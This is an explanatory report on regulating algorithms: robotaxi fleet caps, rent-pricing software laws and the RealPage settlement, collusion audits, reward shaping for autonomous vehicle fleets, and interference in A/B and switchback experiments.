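Recent proposals would limit the number of robotaxis before fleets grow large. In Washington, DC, a revised bill from November 2026 would allow each operator 200 vehicles (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). In October 2026, a London Assembly committee recommended that the national government let Transport for London, the city's transport authority, set fleet limits under rules planned for 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*). Both ideas are untested. New York's license freeze is the closest precedent, but it applied to an already large fleet with human drivers.

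A cap on each operator does not limit the total number of cars if more companies can enter. Three companies with 200 cars each would put 600 on the road, and with riders split among them, they would need more idle cars to keep waits the same. A citywide cap limits the total, but the city then has to decide how to divide the permits among companies. In 2019, New York considered a related idea, tradable credits for time spent driving in the core, but rejected it as too complicated, partly because the city would have had to allocate credits in a way that was fair to new companies.

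A fleet cap also leaves the operator free to choose where its cars go and how long they work. A fleet of 200 would drive about 29,000 miles a day at the 147 miles per car that Open Plans forecast for New York. The operator would have good reason to put much of that mileage downtown because riders are plentiful there, but downtown is also where each extra car delays the most people.

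## Rules for pricing algorithms

A fleet cap limits how many cars an operator can use. Most rules for rent software limit the information it can use or the number of competing landlords it can advise. These rules don't change what landlords and software companies want, so both still gain if they find a permitted way to keep rents high.

### What each rule forbids

San Francisco's ordinance, *Use and Sale of Algorithmic Devices Prohibited*, took effect in October 2024. It bars landlords from using software that performs "calculations of non-public competitor data" to advise them on rents or on whether to leave a unit vacant, and it bars companies from selling them such software. Data still counts as non-public after landlords' names are removed. A program can still use advertised rents and the landlord's own records.

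New York's statewide law on shared pricing software took effect on December 15, 2025. It forbids landlords to use such software and forbids companies to help landlords avoid competing by licensing it to them, as HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025) explains. The law covers only programs that perform a "coordinating function", which the law firm Rosenberg & Estis describes as collecting information from other owners and combining it to make recommendations. That description includes programs that use advertised rents as well as those that use confidential leases, but not programs that work only from one landlord's records, so the law is narrower than a ban on algorithmic pricing.

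California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, amends the state's main antitrust law and applies to every industry. It covers pricing algorithms that two or more companies use and that draw on competitors' data, public or private. A company that uses one breaks the law only if it does so as part of an agreement to restrain trade or coerces another company into adopting the recommended price.

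The broadest rules forbid the price recommendations themselves. Hoboken, New Jersey, bars landlords from using software to coordinate or recommend rents, according to Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026). Read literally, the rule would stop a landlord from using a program that only detects a slump sooner and cuts the rent. Terziev and Gulker argue in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* (2026) that software's effect on renters depends on its data and goals, which is a good objection to a rule this broad.

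| What the rule forbids | Responding faster to demand | Pooling private data | Coordinating with public data | Separate programs that learn high prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using competitors' private data (San Francisco) | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Coordinating through shared software (New York) | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Algorithmic recommendations (Hoboken, read literally) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

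### High prices without shared data

The programs that Calvano and colleagues studied did not share confidential data or rely on the same software company, so rules on confidential data or shared software would not have applied to them.

An even simpler program can get around these rules by accident. In the earlier three-firm example, competition brings all three prices to $2.50. Suppose each firm uses its own program, which has data only on that firm's past prices and sales, and the three prices have always moved together. Whenever all three prices rose by $1, each firm sold one unit less, although a firm that raised its price alone would have sold three less. Each program therefore estimates that sales equal 10 minus the price and recommends $5.

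The firms would also charge $5 if they set prices jointly. At that price each firm sells 5 units, as its program predicted, so nothing prompts a correction. A program could detect the mistake by changing its price at random times, while the other two prices stay the same. But no data rule requires this, and a firm earning cartel profits has little reason to do so voluntarily.

### The federal settlement

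RealPage's settlement with the US Justice Department sets rules on data and requires changes to the software's design. A North Carolina judge has approved it, according to WSOC-TV. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms, which set separate rules for running the software and for training it.

When the software recommends a rent, it can use public information and the landlord's own records, but generally not competitors' private data. As an exception, if the owner of a new building has less than two years of records for it and no comparable building to draw on, RealPage can use another owner's data from a different metropolitan area. It can't use the same outside data for two competing owners in one area.

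RealPage is allowed to train its models on private data that is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from an active lease. Its three existing models predict whether people will apply for an apartment or renew a lease. These models are allowed to distinguish between states but not cities, and future models trained on private data aren't allowed to distinguish between states either. RealPage mostly can't train on rents, though one model can use past renewal offers.

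These terms should stop the software from learning that landlords across town are raising rents this month. It can still learn how renters in general respond, which is useful for forecasting.

The design terms address problems that data rules would miss. The Justice Department alleged that the software treated its lower limit on rents as fixed but let recommendations exceed the upper one. RealPage must now let recommendations pass both limits by the same percentage, which each landlord chooses. It also can't artificially reduce the number of apartments the software aims to fill or reward landlords for accepting recommendations. The rule on filling apartments matters most for the social loss, because empty units are a large part of it.

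Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, called the deal a sham, telling Common Dreams that "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" Hepner is right that the data terms leave this gap, since a program can read advertised rents and recommend whatever is best for all its customers together. That could still violate antitrust law, but somebody would have to detect and prove it. The Justice Department still supported the terms after receiving eight public comments, according to its *Response to Public Comments* (2026).

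### What breaking the rules costs

Morgan Lewis lists 14 cities and counties with rules on rent software, 13 of them in force by August 2026. Penalties vary a lot. In San Francisco, a violation can cost $1,000 per apartment per month, so a year of illegal use in a 200-unit building could cost $2.4 million. If the software adds about $25 a month per apartment, as Calder-Wang and Kim estimate, it would bring in $60,000 that year. On those figures, a landlord who sees more than a 1-in-40 chance of paying the full penalty would do better to stop using the software.

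In July and August 2026, tenants began suing large landlords under these laws in San Francisco, San Diego, Seattle and Philadelphia, and Providence brought its own case. A landlord that complies with the federal settlement may still lose, because a city can define forbidden data differently. San Francisco's definition, for example, has no exception for private data that is a year old.

Older antitrust suits have produced more money. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters who had sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators (Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate for 2019 implies about $105 million a month in extra rent, so the settlements equal less than three and a half months of it. The comparison is rough because the estimate covers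 every landlord using the software, while the settlements cover only some. But if the estimate is roughly right, the payments alone are a weak deterrent.

A judge ruled in July 2026 that, because of the renters' settlements, the attorneys general of Washington, DC, and four states can still seek fines and court orders but not damages for residents (Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). The litigation has produced settlements but no verdict on the main question of whether the software raised rents.

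### Are rent recommendations free speech?

RealPage sued Berkeley, California, in April 2025, before the city's ban on algorithmic rent-setting took effect. The company argued that its recommendations are "rental advice" and that banning them suppresses speech, according to the Open Markets Institute's *RealPage Claims Berkeley Ban on Algorithmic Rent-Setting Violated Its Free Speech*. Berkeley paused the ban to avoid a costly legal battle, according to Shelterforce's *Legislators Push Back Against Rent Setting Software* (2025). RealPage dropped the case in January 2026, so no court ruled on its speech claim there.

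On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision of New York's law that forbids landlords to set rents using recommendations from coordinating software. The court treated the recommendations as commercial speech even though software generates them, according to Devlin in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*. A state can restrict commercial speech only if it shows a reasonable fit between the restriction and its purpose. Caproni found that New York would probably fail to show this, but called the decision a "close call".

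The ruling blocks only part of the law, and New York has asked the court to reconsider, which RealPage opposes (Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). If the court's reasoning stands, it also threatens city bans such as San Francisco's, which likewise restricts advice about rents. A rule that limits only the data going into a program might be easier to defend, but courts have not decided this. The federal settlement is safer from challenge because RealPage agreed to it.

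Disclosure rules have done better so far. A separate New York law makes companies tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The law survived a free-speech challenge from retailers in 2025, according to Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*, and the retailers have appealed. But telling renters that an algorithm set their rent doesn't give them cheaper options.

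### Did the bans lower rents?

No published study appears to compare rents before and after any of these bans. Existing research mostly measures what happened when landlords adopted the software, and removing it may not reverse those effects. A landlord who has learned from a program that high rents are profitable may keep charging them without it.

Opponents of the bans point out that rents rose anyway. The Washington Examiner's *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026) reports that asking rents rose 7.3% over a year in New York City and 16.9% in San Francisco. These figures can't show that the bans failed, because the software's effect on rents is too small to see in them. If coordination added about 1.5% to rents and a ban removed all of it, a rent that would have risen 18.7% would rise 16.9% instead.

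San Francisco's rents could also have risen for other reasons, including a housing shortage and the city's AI boom, which Alvarado (2026) examines in *SF's AI Housing Crisis Is Breaking The Rules of Econ 101*. The city's ban began well before the year in question, so it might have caused a one-time fall in rents before then. New York's law had been in force for only about six months. Cities are also more likely to pass bans when rents are already climbing, which makes cities with bans look worse even if the bans do nothing.

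Falling rents wouldn't show that a ban had worked either. They could fall because a large employer left or thousands of new apartments opened. The software cuts rents faster in a slump, so a ban might slow the fall. A good study would have to separate that effect from any change in coordination.

### A comparison that could tell

Researchers could compare rents in buildings whose managers used the software before the ban with rents in similar buildings in the same city whose managers did not. A boom raises rents in both groups, so measuring how the gap between them changes removes most of the boom's effect. Researchers could then subtract the change in the same gap in cities without a ban, to remove the effect of anything that affected the software's users everywhere.

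This comparison would still miss part of the benefit, because landlords without the software also raise rents when their competitors do. In the three-firm example, ending joint pricing cuts the price at A and B from $3.18 to $2.50, or 21%. It also cuts C's price by 8%, from $2.73 to $2.50. A study that used C as its benchmark would subtract C's fall and estimate the ban's effect at only 13 percentage points. It would capture more of the effect by comparing whole neighborhoods where many landlords used the software with neighborhoods where few did.

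Occupancy data would help explain the result. If a ban ends coordination, rents should fall and buildings should fill up. If it mainly deprives landlords of good forecasts, more apartments should stand empty in a slump because landlords will be slow to cut rents.

Timing is a bigger problem, because once RealPage changed its software nationwide, cities without bans were no longer a clean comparison. The best period to study probably starts with each city's ban (October 2024 in San Francisco, February 2025 in Philadelphia) and ends with the federal settlement in November 2025. Even then, to detect a 1.5% change in rents, researchers would need rents from signed leases in thousands of buildings and the date each building stopped using private data.

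A public register of which buildings use the software would make such a study much easier. Los Angeles is considering registration programs among other rules, according to MyNewsLA's *LA City Looks to Regulate Rent-Setting Technology* (2026).

### Auditing prices instead of data

Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed a different kind of rule in their 2024 paper *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. A regulator would test whether a program's prices make sense for a firm that is competing, whatever data the program uses. For each price the program charged, the regulator would estimate how much more the firm would have earned on those occasions by charging another price, with competitors' prices unchanged. This missed profit is called calibrated regret. A program that competes well keeps it close to zero, because it soon moves to the better price.

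When the three firms in the example all charge $5, each earns $25. If one of them cut its price to $3.33 while the others stayed at $5, it would sell 10 units and earn $33.33, or $8.33 more. A program that keeps the price at $5 despite this possible gain fails the audit, whether the firm has a secret agreement, fears retaliation or has misjudged demand. The regulator doesn't have to work out which. At $2.50, no firm can gain by changing only its own price, so all three pass.

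Hartline, Long and Zhang proved that, with enough data, programs that compete well can pass this audit and programs that have settled on collusive prices cannot. The program has to try other prices occasionally so the regulator can tell what they would have earned. Gathering enough data could be slow for rents, because a building may sign only a few leases a month.

The audit also depends on the firm's costs. A firm with costs of $3.33 a unit would be right to charge $5 when its competitors do, so a firm with no costs could pass the audit by claiming that it has them. Hartline and Zhang, with Chang Wang, acknowledged this problem in 2025 and suggested that regulators limit the costs a firm can claim to a reasonable range. The audit is the most promising answer to programs that learn independently to charge high prices, but the case for it is so far only mathematical.

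### Marketplaces that reward price cuts

An online marketplace can make price cuts more profitable through its rules for which sellers customers see. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied such rules in their 2023 paper *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, using theory and simulated sellers that used Q-learning, as in Calvano and colleagues' experiment.

Suppose two sellers with no costs evenly split ten customers a day, and each customer will pay up to $10 for one item. If both sellers charge $10, each earns $50. If the marketplace showed customers only the cheaper seller, a seller that cut its price to $9 would earn $90 that day. But its competitor could undercut it the next morning, so two patient sellers may still prefer to keep charging $10.

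Now suppose the marketplace keeps showing customers the seller that cut its price until that seller raises it or a competitor undercuts it by more than $6. A seller can then cut its price to $6 and earn $60 a day indefinitely, because its competitor would have to pay customers to win them back. This is more profitable than sharing the market at $10.

The simulations supported the idea that a marketplace can lower prices, but suggested that the full benefit may require rules like this one, which depend on sellers' past behavior and treat sellers unequally. When products differ, such rules leave some buyers worse off because they would have preferred a seller they no longer see. This rule also suits apartments poorly, because one building can't take every renter in the city, however low its rent.

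The marketplace also has a private objective. With a 10% commission, it earns $10 a day from the ten customers at a price of $10, but only $6 at a price of $6. It gains from the lower price only if enough new customers arrive, which Johnson and colleagues found can happen. A marketplace that expects to lose money from the rule has no reason to adopt it on its own.

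## Training fleets on their effect on others

Charges, caps and audits change which choices best serve an operator's objective, while reward shaping changes the objective itself. For a fleet that learns its own routes, the natural term to add to the reward is a penalty for the delay its cars cause other people.

Rewarding each car only for a shorter average trip backfired in the Csömör simulations, probably because the reward didn't show whether a car's own choices had helped. A reward that isolates each car's own effect is more promising.

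### One car's effect

Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, give each fleet car i the reward

r_i = −e_i − β m_i.

Here e_i is the car's own travel time, and m_i is the delay it adds to everyone else's trips. The social weight β sets how much that delay counts. At β = 0, only the car's own travel time counts, and at β = 1, a second of delay to others counts as much as a second of its own travel time.

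Each training day follows the same steps:

1. Cars set off in order of departure time. Human drivers pick routes according to habits they formed earlier. Each fleet car picks one of four routes, based on its trip, its departure time and how long earlier cars took on the same trip.
2. The simulator records every car's travel time.
3. For each fleet car, the simulator runs the day again without that car. All the others keep their routes and departure times. The time they save in total is m_i.
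4. The program combines the car's own travel time with m_i to get its reward.
5. The car's learning algorithm, REINFORCE, makes routes that earned high rewards more likely in future.

Suppose ten cars use Pigou's roads. A trip on the narrow road takes 6 minutes times the number of cars on it, and a trip on the long road always takes 60 minutes. With all ten on the narrow road, each trip takes an hour, and every car delays the other nine by 6 minutes each, or 54 in total. At β = 1, a car's reward there is −60 − 54 = −114, compared with −60 on the long road, where it delays nobody, so it learns to switch. Once five cars remain on the narrow road, each takes 30 minutes and delays the other four by 24 minutes in total, for a reward of −54. None of them gains by leaving, and having five cars there also minimizes total travel time.

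### A toll that nobody pays

A toll worth β m_i of a driver's time would change route choice in the same way, with β = 1 corresponding to the full toll and β = 0.1 to a tenth of it. But the extra term doesn't charge anyone money, so it can reroute a trip without giving any rider a reason to skip the trip.

At β = 1, a car's reward is the total time everyone would spend travelling without the car, minus the total with it present. Engineers call this a difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, call it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as if he had never lived. They proved that any switch of route that raises the car's reward must lower the total travel time by the same amount, because the total without the car doesn't depend on which route it takes.

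Rewarding every agent with the total would also encourage it to improve that total. But in a large system, the other agents' effects obscure its own. Subtracting what the total would be without that agent removes much of this noise. Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on routers that forward data. Routing costs were up to 32% higher when each router sent data along the lowest-cost path than when routers learned from difference rewards.

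*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a survey of links between game theory and reinforcement learning, points out that the difference reward has the same formula as a well-known auction payment, which charges each bidder what its presence costs the others. The survey also distinguishes reward-shaping terms that leave the best behavior unchanged and can only help a system learn it from those, such as tolls, that are meant to change the behavior.

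Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) blur this distinction in an earlier paper, *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They present it as an advantage that their version of the term leaves the equilibria unchanged. They tested it on the 22-driver network described earlier, where everyone taking the shorter route was best for each driver and for the group. The term helped ten learning cars find that pattern, and human drivers' trips took about 51 seconds on average instead of 61 to 70. But the proof that the equilibria stay the same assumes that whatever is faster for a car is also better for everyone else. That is false on Pigou's roads, where a term that preserved the equilibrium would leave all the cars on the narrow road.

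### Ingolstadt and Provins

The 2026 experiments simulate traffic on road networks from Ingolstadt, Germany, with 1,035 vehicles, and Provins, France, with 523. On both networks, the interests of a fleet and other drivers can conflict. Human drivers first spent 300 simulated days learning their routes. Some then switched to autonomous vehicles, which kept the same trips and the same four possible routes, so the fleet added no traffic. The fleet trained for 10,000 days, or about 27 years of daily trips, and was then tested for 100 days. The researchers ran each experiment with three random seeds, which set the simulation's chance events.

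The table shows how much travel times in Ingolstadt changed when 40% of vehicles were autonomous, compared with before the fleet arrived. A minus sign means shorter trips, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across repeated runs.

| Social weight | Human drivers | Fleet cars | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (selfish) | +1.66% ± 0.19 | −3.74% ± 0.75 | −0.50% ± 0.41 |
| β = 0.1 | +1.06% ± 0.17 | −3.79% ± 0.71 | −0.88% ± 0.39 |
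| β = 0.2 | about +1.0% | about −2.5% | about −0.4% |

On a ten-minute trip, the selfish fleet saved its own passengers about 22 seconds and delayed each human driver by about 10. With β at 0.1, human drivers were still about 6 seconds slower than before the fleet arrived, so the added term removed a little over a third of the delay. In Provins, the selfish fleet also lengthened human drivers' trips, and setting β to 0.1 again reduced the delay.

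### Did the fleet gain from acting socially?

Psarou and colleagues stress that the fleet's own trips also got shorter when β rose from 0 to 0.1. That gain was 0.05 percentage points, or a third of a second on a ten-minute trip, while the fleet's results varied by more than 0.7 points between runs. The improvement for everyone together, 0.38 points, is about as large as its variation between runs. Only the improvement for human drivers, 0.60 points, is clearly larger than its variation, which is less than 0.2 points.

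The spread may overstate the uncertainty, because some seeds may suit the fleet better whatever its reward. If so, comparing the two rewards within each seed would be fairer, and Psarou and colleagues say the effect was consistent across repetitions. But even if β made no difference to the fleet, the fleet would still do better with it in all three seeds one time in eight, by chance. It is safer to conclude that a small social weight helped human drivers with little or no loss to the fleet.

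The fleet may lose so little because the "selfish" cars each learned alone, so they ignored the delay they caused to the rest of their own fleet, which made up 40% of the traffic. An operator that wanted only to shorten its own passengers' trips would already count that delay. A comparison with a fleet whose cars count delays to one another but not to outsiders would be more revealing, but the 2026 paper doesn't report one.

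The 2025 paper by Psarou and colleagues compares fleets trained to count delays to everyone with fleets trained to count only their own, but its evidence is thin. On the 22-driver network, the choice made little difference, as one would expect where the same route is best for everyone. The researchers also trained 10 cars among 111 drivers on a network from Saint-Arnoult, where interests can conflict. Counting delays to everyone cut total travel time by 5 seconds out of more than seven and a half hours. The fleet cars saved about 7 seconds in total, so human drivers lost about 2. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

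### How much weight others' time needs

A decade earlier, Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, asked how much drivers would need to care about one another, using a weight λ that means the same as β. They first tried it on a small network of the kind Braess described, where 100 drivers average 3.75 minutes if they are selfish and at best 3.5. The table shows the share of the possible saving achieved at different weights on this network and on Pigou's roads, assuming that every driver uses the same weight.

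| Weight on others' time | Pigou's roads | Çolak and colleagues' small network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | Almost 40% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Giving a small weight to a fleet's effect on other drivers makes a large difference because the first cars to leave a crowded road lose little time themselves and save others a lot. A charge set too low still works well for the same reason.

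Çolak and colleagues then used mobile phone records to estimate morning traffic in Boston, the San Francisco Bay Area, Rio de Janeiro, Lisbon and Porto. Replacing selfish routes with the best possible ones would save between 1.1 minutes per trip in Porto and 2.6 in Rio and the Bay Area, and modest weights again achieved much of this saving. More drivers would save time than lose it, although most would hardly notice the difference. These figures are upper limits because the calculation assumes that every driver follows the same rule.

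A low weight isn't always enough. The 2025 paper by Psarou and colleagues cites work by Guni Sharon and others showing that an underestimated toll can leave traffic about as slow as no toll at all.

### Why did a larger weight backfire?

Across the five cities, average travel time generally fell as the weight β rose, with exceptions in Ingolstadt and Provins. At β = 0.2 in Ingolstadt, human drivers did slightly better than at 0.1, but the fleet lost so much that the overall gain was no larger than with selfish cars. Both the fleet and the system as a whole did worse at β = 0.5 in Ingolstadt and at β = 1 in Provins.

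This is surprising. In the standard road model, each road's delay depends only on its own traffic, and one car's effect is tiny. If human drivers also keep their routes, the fleet settles on routes that minimize a blend of everyone's total travel time and a second quantity. Raising β from 0 to 1 shifts the blend toward total travel time, so that total can't rise. The experiment must therefore break at least one of these assumptions or keep the cars from learning the right routes.

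One possible explanation is noise. Removing a car can change who gets through a traffic light or finds a gap at a junction, which can affect trips far from its route. *Traffic at the edge of chaos* found that when roads carry close to their maximum flow, small disturbances cause large swings in travel time. Suppose that removing one car from Ingolstadt makes each of the other 1,034 trips randomly about a second longer or shorter. Their total then typically varies by about 32 seconds. This adds 3 seconds of noise to the car's reward at β = 0.1 but 16 seconds at β = 0.5, which could easily hide the effect of choosing a better route. Unlike the 2026 version of the reward, the 2025 version limited how much any one driver's delay could count, and it worked on the small network even with a far higher β.

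Cars that learn separately can also settle on poor joint behavior even when they share a goal. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives an example in which two agents share one reward and choose among three actions. They earn 10 if both choose the first, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. They lose 20 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and any other mismatch earns nothing. While its partner is still choosing at random, an agent averages −3.3 from the first action, −4.7 from the second and 1.3 from the third. Both agents therefore come to favor the third action and earn 4 instead of 10. Fleet cars trying out routes at the same time could likewise come to prefer routes that are safe but slow.

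Junctions may add to this problem, because the delay on one road can depend on traffic on another. In the 22-driver network, cars on the shorter route had to give way, so cars that set off later could delay earlier ones. Psarou and colleagues (2025) point out that this made the traffic each car was learning about even less stable.

*Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that the problem lies in the learning rather than the goal. With the full weight of 1, total travel time came within 0.35% of the optimum. But a single program chose routes for all 1,700 travelers on a test network, and an exact formula replaced the noisy simulator. This setting is much easier than Ingolstadt, so the result can't settle the question. A more direct test would start with the routes the Ingolstadt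 cars learned at β = 0.1 and continue training at β = 1, averaging each comparison over several runs to reduce noise. A drop in total travel time would suggest that the original failure was in the learning.

### Training only some of the cars

Rerunning each simulated day once for each of 414 fleet cars takes about 4.14 million extra simulations over 10,000 days. Psarou and colleagues tried to avoid some of these simulations by adding the social term only for the most influential cars and leaving the others selfish. To find the influential cars, they simulated 800,000 days with many different combinations of routes. They counted a car as influential if total travel time differed a lot, on average, between days when it took different routes.

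The table gives the results for Ingolstadt at β = 0.1. For methods that need the ranking, the last column includes the 800,000 simulations used to produce it.

| Cars with the social term | Human drivers | Cars with the term | Other fleet cars | Extra simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +1.06% | −3.79% | – | 4.14 million |
| Most influential 50% | +1.17% | −3.51% | −4.05% | 2.87 million |
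| Most influential 40% | +1.25% | −3.30% | −4.10% | 2.46 million |
| Most influential 10% | +1.50% | +0.18% | −4.21% | 1.22 million |
| Random 10% | +1.60% | −3.45% | −3.78% | 0.42 million |

Choosing the top 40% kept about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers and cut the extra simulations by about 40%. The ranking may not have been worth the effort, though. With 10% of cars, picking the most influential helped human drivers only 0.1 points more than picking at random, a difference within the spread between runs.

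The most influential 10% also lost time for the others' benefit. Their trips became 0.18% longer, while the selfish cars in the same fleet saved 4.21%. On a ten-minute trip, the influential cars would lose one second and the selfish cars would save 25. The reward may not explain the whole gap. Influential cars may have had less time to save in the first place, and the paper doesn't report how the same cars fared when they were selfish. The randomly chosen cars, which should resemble the rest of the fleet, fell behind it by only a third of a percentage point. Still, an operator that used the ranking would give some riders consistently slower trips because their routes affected other cars most.

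Even the reduced amount of computation would be hard to manage for a large service. The robotaxi simulation of San Francisco described earlier had 68,000 trips a day. Rerunning each day once per trip, over 10,000 days, would take 680 million simulations of a much bigger city.

Wang and colleagues avoid reruns by calculating each car's effect from the formula t(x) + x t′(x) for every road on its route. This takes far less computation but misses some effects because it treats each road separately. In one of the 2025 simulations by Psarou and colleagues, for example, a car added almost 10 seconds to the trip of another that had set off earlier, because the later car had priority where their routes met.

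### From the simulator to the street

The human drivers in Ingolstadt stopped learning once the fleet arrived, but real drivers would notice if a road became faster. In the version of Pigou's roads where the narrow road takes 2x hours, traffic splits evenly and every trip takes an hour. Suppose a fleet replaces 40% of the drivers, taken equally from both roads, and is trained at β = 1 while the remaining drivers keep their habits. All the fleet cars learn to take the long road. The narrow road then takes 36 minutes, and the average trip falls to about 53 minutes. Once the human drivers adapt, they refill the narrow road, as they did with the small fleet described earlier, and the benefit disappears.

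Adaptation could also reduce the harm from a selfish fleet, since drivers can switch routes when their usual one becomes slower. The Ingolstadt results may therefore overstate both the harm and the benefit of correcting it. Some simulations do let people adapt, such as the one in *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (2026), where human drivers choose routes each day based on recent travel times.

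In theory, the outcome can be good or bad when selfish drivers respond. If each driver takes one of several parallel roads and delays rise linearly with traffic, *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) proves that the upper limit on the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 when everyone is selfish to 1.2 when half of drivers fully count their effect on others, and to 1 when all do. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, proved that a mixture of altruistic and selfish drivers can be worse than universal selfishness if the two groups have different routes available. With linear delays, the mixture can raise total travel time by as much as 50%, and the worst case occurs when the groups are the same size. Brown's result is a worst-case limit for a class of networks, so it doesn't predict what would happen in Ingolstadt.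 It also can't explain why larger weights failed there, since the human drivers in that experiment never changed their habits.

An operator would also depend on its traffic model more than the travel-time results suggest, because it can measure how long a trip took but can't observe the same morning without one of its cars. If the model underestimates every delay by half, the effect is the same as halving β, which would do limited damage on Pigou's roads. Errors that differ between streets are more serious, because the fleet would send cars to the streets where the model most underestimates the delay.

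Finally, the reward includes only the travel time of vehicles in the simulation. A quiet residential street often has the lowest marginal delay because few vehicles are there to slow down. A fleet trained only to reduce delay might send more cars past people's homes as β rose. A term for noise or danger could correct this, but someone would have to decide how many seconds of delay a quiet street is worth. The simulated cars also always had a trip to make. The same reward could in principle help an empty robotaxi choose between circling and parking, if parking were an option and the reward accounted for the curb space it occupied.

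## Changing the algorithm in real traffic

An operator can't rerun a day in a real city without one of the cars, as it could in a simulator, so it has to run an experiment to learn how a new algorithm affects other drivers. Technology companies normally use an A/B test, which gives the new algorithm to a random group of users, leaves everyone else on the old one and compares the two groups. This works well when the groups don't affect each other, but drivers who share roads do, so an A/B test can make a harmful algorithm look like an improvement.

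### How an A/B test can hide harm

Suppose 100 drivers use Pigou's two roads. The long road takes an hour, and the narrow one takes 0.6 minutes for every car on it. Their navigation app starts by sending half the drivers down each road, which is the system optimum. The narrow road then takes 30 minutes, and the average trip takes 45. The company that runs the app then tests a version that gives each user the fastest route.

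Half the drivers get the new version, and all 50 of them take the narrow road. Another 25 drivers, who have the old version, also take that road, and the trip along it now lasts 45 minutes. Trips average 45 minutes with the new version and 52.5 with the old one. The new version appears to save 7.5 minutes, but everyone averaged 45 minutes before the test, so the whole difference is delay that its users caused to the comparison group.

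| Drivers with the new version | Their average trip (minutes) | Other drivers' average (minutes) | Saving the test shows | Actual change in everyone's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 45.0 | – | – |
| 10% | 33.0 | 46.5 | 13.5 | +0.2 |
| 50% | 45.0 | 52.5 | 7.5 | +3.8 |
| 90% | 57.0 | 58.5 | 1.5 | +12.2 |
| 100% | 60.0 | – | – | +15.0 |

The smallest tests are the most misleading, and companies usually start small to limit the damage if a change goes wrong. An A/B test could also make a good change look bad. If all users started with the fastest-route version and the company tried the even split on half of them, the split would seem to add 7.5 minutes, although giving it to everyone would save 15. A company that trusted the test would reject system-optimal routing even though its own users would benefit.

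Statisticians call this problem interference, and it affects fleets as well as navigation apps. *When Does Interference Matter?* discusses marketplaces in which users compete for limited supply. One of its examples, taken from a 2024 paper, is a ride-hail company that tests a lower surge price. Riders who get the discount may take cars that the comparison group would otherwise have had.

Let T(p) be the average trip time of drivers with the new algorithm when a share p of all drivers have it, and let C(p) be the average for the rest. An A/B test measures T(p) − C(p), but the effect of a full launch is T(1) − C(0). The spillover, C(p) − C(0), is the change for drivers who still have the old algorithm. When half the drivers have the new algorithm, the A/B difference is −7.5 minutes and the spillover is +7.5 minutes. The effect of a full launch is +15 minutes.

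The definitions come from Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021). In *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, they measured the error in real internet video traffic. Early in the pandemic, Netflix capped the data rate of its videos to reduce the load on the internet. The cap seemed to reduce congestion, but in an A/B test the capped streams did slightly worse than the others.

To find out why, the researchers used two very similar links between Netflix and an internet provider, both congested at peak hours. For five days they capped 95% of the streams on one link and 5% on the other. On each link, capped streams had about 5% lower throughput (data received per second) than uncapped ones. But compared with uncapped streams on the other link, throughput on the mostly capped link was 12% higher for capped streams and 16% higher for the few uncapped ones. The cap had freed capacity for all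 streams on the link, so a comparison within one link did not show the benefit.

Spang and colleagues also produced the opposite error in a laboratory, where ten applications shared one link. Applications that opened two connections got twice the throughput of those that opened one, regardless of how many opened two. When all ten opened two, none got more throughput than when all ten opened one, and the share of data they had to resend tripled.

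### Switching a whole city back and forth

In a switchback experiment, the operator gives everyone the same algorithm at any one time and alternates between the old and new versions, which avoids the comparison between neighbors. On Pigou's roads, trips would average 45 minutes on old-version days and an hour on new-version days, so the company would see the full 15-minute loss.

Spang and colleagues checked the method by picking days from their data as if they had run only one experiment at a time. Alternating capped and uncapped days gave results close to those from the two links. A single switch between Thursday and Friday was less reliable, because it mixed the effect of the cap with that of the weekend. Strict daily alternation largely avoids that problem because a week has an odd number of days, so each day of the week gets both versions within two weeks.

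The method has its own weakness, called carry-over, in which one period affects the next. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) points out that a new dispatch rule changes where drivers are in the city, and they are still in those places when the old rule returns. Suppose a new algorithm shortens the average trip by 2 minutes, and a quarter of that effect lasts into the next day. Trips on days with the old algorithm are then half a minute shorter than they would otherwise be, so the experiment finds a saving of only 1.5 minutes.

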